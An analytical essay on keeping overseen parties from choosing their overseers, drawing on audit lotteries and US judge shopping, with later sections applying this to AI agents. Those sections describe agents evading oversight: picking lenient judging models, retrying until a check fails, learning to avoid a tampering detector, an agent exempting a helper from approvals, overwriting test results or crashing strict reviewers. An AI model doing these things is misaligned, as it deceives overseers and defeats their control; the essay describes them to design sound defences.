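A rule succeeds when the probability of getting any given overseer is the same whatever the overseen party does. If a and b are any two courses of action open to the party, and o is any overseer, then

P(o | a) = P(o | b).

An overseer's terms and settings are part of o, so an inspector with half the budget counts as a different overseer. The test also applies after the appointment. A party that can get an inspector dismissed in March can change the probability of having that inspector in April.

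How badly a rule fails can be measured by the largest change the overseen agent can make to any one overseer's chance of being chosen. A company that freely picks one of ten auditors can move any auditor's chance from zero to 100%.

The test must compare only actions that leave the kind of work unchanged, because the choice of overseer should depend on the kind of work. A neuroscience paper, for example, should go to neuroscientists. A rule can also pass the test and still produce bad oversight, as when a lottery chooses among lazy inspectors.

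### Who makes the appointment

A lottery with equal odds closes the gap completely, as long as the party can't alter the pool, refuse the result or ask for another draw. For example, if three auditors in a pool of ten are lenient, a single draw gives a plant a lenient auditor 30% of the time. If the plant may reject one auditor and draw again from the other nine, that rises to 53%.

The main evidence for choosing overseers by lottery is the Gujarat experiment. A lottery with equal odds does little harm where the candidates are interchangeable, as the audit firms in Gujarat roughly were, but a great deal where they are specialists, as at a journal.

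A third party, such as an editor, committee or regulator, can choose an overseer suited to the work. This keeps the choice out of the overseen party's reach only if the third party ignores the overseen party's wishes, which outsiders can rarely check. Editors who stopped taking authors' suggestions for reviewers come fairly close to meeting this condition. US audit committees have the legal power to choose the auditor, but managers seem to have kept much of their influence over the choice. A third party may also know less than the overseen party about who is competent.

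Probability caps limit the gap but don't eliminate it. A cap of 0.5 leaves a gap of up to 50 percentage points, and a cap of 0.9 leaves one of up to 90. Low caps reduce the quality of assigned reviewers least at large conferences, where many reviewers are about equally good.

### Pay, removal and settings

Paying the overseer a fixed fee from a common fund prevents the client from using payment as influence, because the client can't make the fee depend on the report. The fund has to collect the money through a compulsory levy, or a client could still withhold it. A fixed fee alone doesn't stop the client from influencing the overseer's nomination or renewal. Only the Gujarat experiment tested such a fund, and its results can't separate the fund's effect from the lottery's.

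For removal, the rule to aim for is a fixed term, with dismissal only for a stated cause and only by someone other than the overseen party. This keeps removal out of that party's reach if it has no hold over whoever judges the cause. None of the cases tests the full rule, so the argument for it is indirect. The notice rule for inspectors general left the decision with the President, and EU rotation law sets a maximum term instead of a fixed one. A single term works better than a renewable one, since an overseer who hopes for a second term has a reason to be lenient in the first. Under this rule, though, a lazy or incompetent overseer may stay for years.

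Denying an AI agent write access to an evaluator's settings prevents it from influencing its oversight through configuration, and this rule has the clearest evidence of any here. In Atinafu and Cohen's experiment, this restriction stopped every scripted attack on the evaluator. It made runs somewhat longer, and it requires people to make any legitimate changes to the evaluator themselves.

### Rechecks and public notice

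A second overseer who repeats part of the first one's work doesn't change who the first one is, so the gap stays the same, but it does change how much the overseen party gains from its choice. Suppose an inspector protects 15,000 of expected income by slanting a report. If a second inspector rechecks one report in five and always catches a slanted one, the first inspector earns more by being honest only when the penalty exceeds 75,000. If the second inspector rechecks one in twenty, the penalty has to exceed 300,000, or thirty years of fees from a client that pays 10,000 a year.

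Rechecks are worth their cost mainly because they also catch bribery and carelessness, which appointment rules can't detect. But the overseen party mustn't be able to choose the rechecker either.

Requiring public notice of a change of overseer doesn't stop the overseen party from making the change. US companies shopped for audit opinions under disclosure rules, and President Trump dismissed inspectors general without giving the notice that the law required. But giving notice takes little effort, and it helps outsiders find out when someone has broken one of the stronger rules.

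### Choosing the pool

Assigning overseers by lottery can fail even if every draw is fair, when the overseen party can choose which lottery to enter. In a state with 40 auditors, ten of them lenient, a statewide draw would give a plant a lenient auditor 25% of the time. If the state instead divided the auditors into four regional pools of ten, with one, two, two and five lenient auditors, a company could raise its chance to 50% by building in the region with five. If a region had only one auditor, a company could be certain of getting that auditor by building there.

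Some plaintiffs in US federal courts pick the judge who will test their claim, which gives them selection influence. Most of the 94 district courts assign cases at random, but some draw only from the judges in the division, or local branch, where the plaintiff files. Filing in a division with one judge lets the plaintiff "pre-select that judge", according to U.S. Courts' *Conference Acts to Promote Random Case Assignment* (2024).

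The best-known example is Amarillo, in the Northern District of Texas. Congress split the district into seven divisions because it is so large that lawyers in remote places may have to drive six hours to Dallas. Brookings' *Effort to curb judge-shopping at the federal courts explained* (2024) describes how the number of judges hearing Amarillo cases fell to one. Matthew Kacsmaryk became the division's only resident judge in 2019, and the district's chief judge took a random 5% of Amarillo's civil cases. In September 2022 a new chief judge, David Godbey, ended this arrangement and assigned every Amarillo case to Kacsmaryk. Two months later a group of anti-abortion doctors sued there over federal rules on abortion drugs, and in April 2023 Kacsmaryk ruled for them.

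The plaintiffs needed little connection to the place. In 1988, Congress stopped requiring a link to the particular division, according to the Brennan Center's *Judge Shopping, Explained* (2025). One plaintiff, a national organisation from Tennessee, had incorporated in Amarillo before suing. The Supreme Court eventually dismissed the case because the plaintiffs lacked standing, the legal right to bring it.

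In March 2024 the Judicial Conference, a body of senior federal judges, recommended that districts assign a case at random among all their judges when the plaintiff asks the court to block or enforce a law across a whole state or the country. In the Northern District, that would have cut the chance of getting Kacsmaryk from 100% to about 6%, or one in 16.

The committee behind the policy foresaw that a plaintiff could get around it by filing a narrow suit, getting the local judge, and then asking for a nationwide order. Van Tatenhove (2024), in *Guidance for Civil Case Assignment in the District Courts*, suggested that courts return such a case to the district-wide draw if the plaintiff widened it within 30 days, or before the case had made significant progress. A plaintiff who waited longer might still keep the local judge.

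### What followed the guidance

The Conference could only advise, because Congress has left case assignment to each district. Within weeks, Godbey (2024) told the Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, that the Northern District's judges had met and the consensus was to change nothing for now. He also thought that any jury trial would have to take place in the division where the plaintiff filed, so a judge from elsewhere would have to travel. That is a real burden, although judges normally decide requests for injunctions without a jury.

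The Brennan Center found that districts in Florida, Indiana, Kentucky, Massachusetts, Pennsylvania and Virginia changed their rules. But voluntary adoption is weak because a plaintiff with a nationwide complaint can usually sue in many places, and needs only one district that declines to change.

In September 2026 northern Texas still assigned cases by division, and the Justice Department was increasingly filing its own cases there, according to KERA News' *Fort Worth-based Chief Judge Reed O’Connor can heavily influence some federal policy* (2026). Daniel and Alex Klerman studied challenges to immigration policy under Presidents Biden and Trump. Liberal and conservative plaintiffs both sought out favourable courts, but only conservatives sought out individual judges. The limited evidence so far suggested that the guidance had not worked. The Klermans recommend assigning cases of national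 importance by a nationwide draw, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Klerman & Klerman on Forum Shopping and Judge Shopping* (2026). Mead's *Ending Judge-Shopping in Cases Challenging Federal Law* points out that Congress already provides for a similar lottery when several parties challenge the same regulation, to decide which appeals court circuit will hear the challenges.

The Brennan Center, which has campaigned for a binding rule, considers choosing a district much less serious than choosing a judge. It compares choosing a district to striking names from a random jury list, and choosing a judge to putting names on it. Both fail the test, but choosing a judge fails it by more. If half of all judges nationally would favour a claim, filing in a district where 12 of 16 would do so raises the plaintiff's chance of a favourable judge from 50% to 75%, and filing in a single-judge division whose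 judge would do so raises it to 100%. The Brennan Center adds that plaintiffs who don't know which judge will hear their case have a reason to make more moderate arguments.

Patent cases show how an exception can undo much of the effect of a lottery. Alan Albright was the only district judge in Waco, in the Western District of Texas, and heard nearly all the patent suits filed there. In July 2022 the chief judge ordered a random draw among 12 judges. Goodwin (2023), a law firm, compared seven months under the new order with the same months a year earlier and found that Albright's share fell from 97% to 49%, still far above the 8% or so that an even draw would have given him.

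The court was still sending Albright new suits related to ones he already had. In October 2022 one company filed 18 suits, and he got them all for this reason. RPX's *Judge Albright Still Sees Most of Waco's Patent Cases* calls the practice the primary cause of his high share, while Goodwin thought it couldn't explain the whole excess. Giving related cases to one judge saves work and avoids conflicting rulings, but it also lets a plaintiff who picked a judge before the lottery began keep that judge for related suits. Albright's share dropped to 14% in March 2023, but RPX later found it back at 48% over a full quarter.

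Patent owners could also have filed in the Eastern District of Texas, where one judge handled 76% of patent filings in 2022, according to Bloomberg Government's *Texas Patent Pendulum Swings Back From West to Eastern District*. Few seem to have moved there at first. By Goodwin's count, the Eastern District's share of national patent filings rose only from 11% to 13%, and Bloomberg Law's *The West Texas Exodus in Patent Law Didn't Materialize* reports "no dramatic dropoff" in the Western District. Many plaintiffs had little reason to leave because they still had even odds of getting Albright.

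### Whoever selects becomes the next target

If the overseen party can't choose its overseer, it has a reason to influence whoever does. Two days after the Judicial Conference announced its policy, opponents in the U.S. Senate wrote to Godbey to dispute it. Schumer, who supported the policy, also pressed Godbey, in letters that Senate Democrats published. McConnell (2025), in *Single-Minded Criticism of Single Judge Divisions*, accused Democrats of trying to bully the Texas courts and attacked the Conference as an "unelected, unaccountable judicial bureaucracy". The decision lay with the district's judges, some of whom stood to lose cases to other judges.

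Some of the objections had substance. Brookings reports one conservative commentator's argument that judges outside the big cities are more open to new conservative legal theories, so a district-wide draw would move such cases towards less sympathetic judges. Random assignment can't settle that dispute, which is about which judges should be in the draw. Each party tends to notice judge shopping when the other benefits. In July 2026 a Republican senator proposed compulsory random assignment in district and appeals courts, in a bill named after a judge he considers biased (Office of Senator Eric Schmitt's *Senator Schmitt Introduces the BOASBERG Act to Block Judicial Shopping* (2026)).

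Adding a selector helps if each step passes on only part of the influence. Suppose a company's lobbying raises the chance of a friendly selector by 20 percentage points, and a friendly selector raises the chance of a lenient auditor by 30 points. The lobbying then raises the chance of a lenient auditor by only six points, provided the company has no other way to affect the choice. If a friendly selector would always appoint a lenient auditor and an unfriendly one never would, the increase would be the full 20 points.

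Central selection also makes the selector more valuable to capture. If 100 plants would each gain 10,000 a year from lenient auditors, capturing the office that appoints all their auditors is worth up to a million a year to the industry. An office should therefore have less discretion the more overseers it appoints. It can publish the pool and the drawing procedure in advance, then draw with a random number that nobody could have known when they were published, such as the result of a later public lottery. Anyone can then check the draw by repeating the calculation. Officials would still decide who enters the pool, but they could tie admission to something measurable, such as accuracy on samples with known pollution levels.

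### When to split the powers

Reformers often propose splitting the powers to appoint, pay and remove an overseer among three bodies. Whether this helps depends on how many of those bodies the overseen party has to win over. Suppose it has a 10% chance of winning over any one body, independently of the others. If it needs all three to get a lenient overseer, splitting the powers cuts its chance from 10% to 0.1%. If any one of them is enough, its chance rises to 27%.

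The power to appoint an overseer is usually worth splitting between two bodies, because both can be required to agree on a name before anyone takes office. Splitting works less well for pay and removal, because an inspector who fears losing either the budget or the job has a reason to avoid offending whoever controls it, no matter how many honest bodies hold the other powers. OpenAI's board gave way to staff and Microsoft even though it held the legal powers of appointment and removal. It is safer to set the budget in advance for the whole term and limit the grounds for dismissal, so that nobody has much discretion over either.

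In a lawsuit, the two sides can also share the choice of judge. *Procedure, Substance, and Judge Shopping* (2026) argues that piecemeal reforms won't end judge shopping, partly because plaintiffs value some judges' procedures as well as their views. It suggests that the only realistic solution may be to let both sides do some shopping. One way would be to name five judges and let each side strike two. If the sides rank the judges in opposite order, the middle one remains. This scheme fails the test because either side's strikes change the result, but their efforts roughly cancel out. An audit has no opposing side to do this, and the people living downstream of a factory, who might fill that role, rarely know one auditor from another.

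### From people to AI agents

The arithmetic of choosing among honest overseers applies equally to AI, because it depends only on how often the overseers err. The problem of pools applies too, since an agent that can choose which test suite or judging model checks its work is in the same position as a plaintiff who chooses to file in Amarillo. Renewal also has a counterpart. If engineers replace any judging model that rejects too much work, lenient models will come to dominate, even if no model cares about keeping its job.

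Engineers have one advantage over legislators: computers can enforce file permissions mechanically. While a President can ignore a notice rule, an agent without write access to a file can't edit it, however strong its reasons, if the engineers have blocked every other way to change it.

A small gap in a rule is more serious when an agent can try to exploit it repeatedly. A factory has one audit a year, while an agent may be able to make hundreds of attempts in an afternoon with little effort. If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of getting round a rule, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63% after 100 attempts and 99% after 500. Rules for agents therefore need to limit the number of attempts and require someone to read the records of them.

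Deterrence transfers poorly from people to AI agents. An auditor can lose a licence and a colluding author can lose a career, but an agent has no legal liability to fear. Developers can train an agent against tampering, but in Uesato and colleagues' experiment, an agent penalised for detected tampering learned to avoid the detector. Legal penalties can still deter the people who deploy the agent and decide what it can access.

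### A coding agent that passes on all four channels

For example, an agent might fix bugs in a company's software. A developer opens a ticket describing a bug, and the agent writes a change to the code. The change goes live if it passes a set of tests and a second AI model, the reviewer, approves it. A program called the dispatcher handles every step after the agent submits its work. The dispatcher runs on a separate machine where the agent has no account.

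To keep the agent from choosing its reviewer, the dispatcher draws one of four reviewers at random when the developer opens the ticket, before the agent sees it. Resubmitted work returns to the same reviewer, because otherwise the agent could try different reviewers until one approved. The agent can't open tickets, and if it splits a task into parts, all the parts go to the original reviewer.

Here every change, including changes to documentation, goes to the reviewer drawn from the pool at the start. Many teams would send documentation changes to a quicker, less thorough reviewer, but that would give the agent a reason to put code in the documentation folder. Changes to sensitive files, such as those that handle payments, also get an extra reviewer. The agent can avoid the extra reviewer only by leaving those files alone, so it can't change them with less review.

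Reviewers need computing time and a place in the pool, though they don't earn money. An agent could overload a reviewer by submitting 50,000 lines at once. The dispatcher therefore sets the time allowance and treats an unfinished review as a refusal. Engineers decide which reviewers to keep by testing them on old changes with known bugs, and ignore how much of the agent's work each one approves.

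The tests and the reviewer's instructions are in a store that the agent can't write to, and the dispatcher copies them to a clean machine for each run. The agent's code has to run during the tests, so it could try to overwrite the results, or to stop the run early and report success. The dispatcher therefore runs that code in a separate process with no access to the results file, and counts a missing result as a failure. The agent may propose better tests, but the old ones apply until a person approves the replacements.

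The last channel is removing the overseer. The agent's account can't cancel a review, put a change live or alter permissions. Any agent started by the overseen agent gets no more access than the overseen agent has, and must submit work through the same dispatcher. That rule would have blocked the hourly helper that GPT-6 Astra exempted from approvals. If a reviewer crashes, the ticket waits until the same reviewer is running again, since otherwise the agent could crash a strict reviewer to get a new one.

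Engineers can then test the whole design, which nobody could do with a president or a board. They run 1,000 tickets with an ordinary agent and 1,000 with a scripted attacker that tries every route they can think of, and record which reviewer gave each final verdict. Each of the four reviewers should give about a quarter of the verdicts in both sets. If any reviewer's share differs between the sets by more than about four percentage points, that would be unlikely by chance and would suggest a leak. The test could miss smaller leaks and any route the engineers hadn't thought of.

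The agent can still revise a bad change until its one reviewer approves it. This does similar damage to influencing the choice of reviewer, so the dispatcher allows three submissions and then passes the ticket to a person. If the agent could appeal every refusal to a second reviewer, each bad change would get two chances of a mistaken approval. Only a developer may therefore appeal, which will sometimes delay legitimate changes.

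The engineers who control the dispatcher now select the overseer. If they belong to the team whose bonus depends on shipping the agent's work, they have a reason to loosen the oversight. The company can give the dispatcher to a separate team and require two people to approve any change to it. That keeps the choice away from the agent and makes it harder for the product team to influence, but managers can still overrule both teams.
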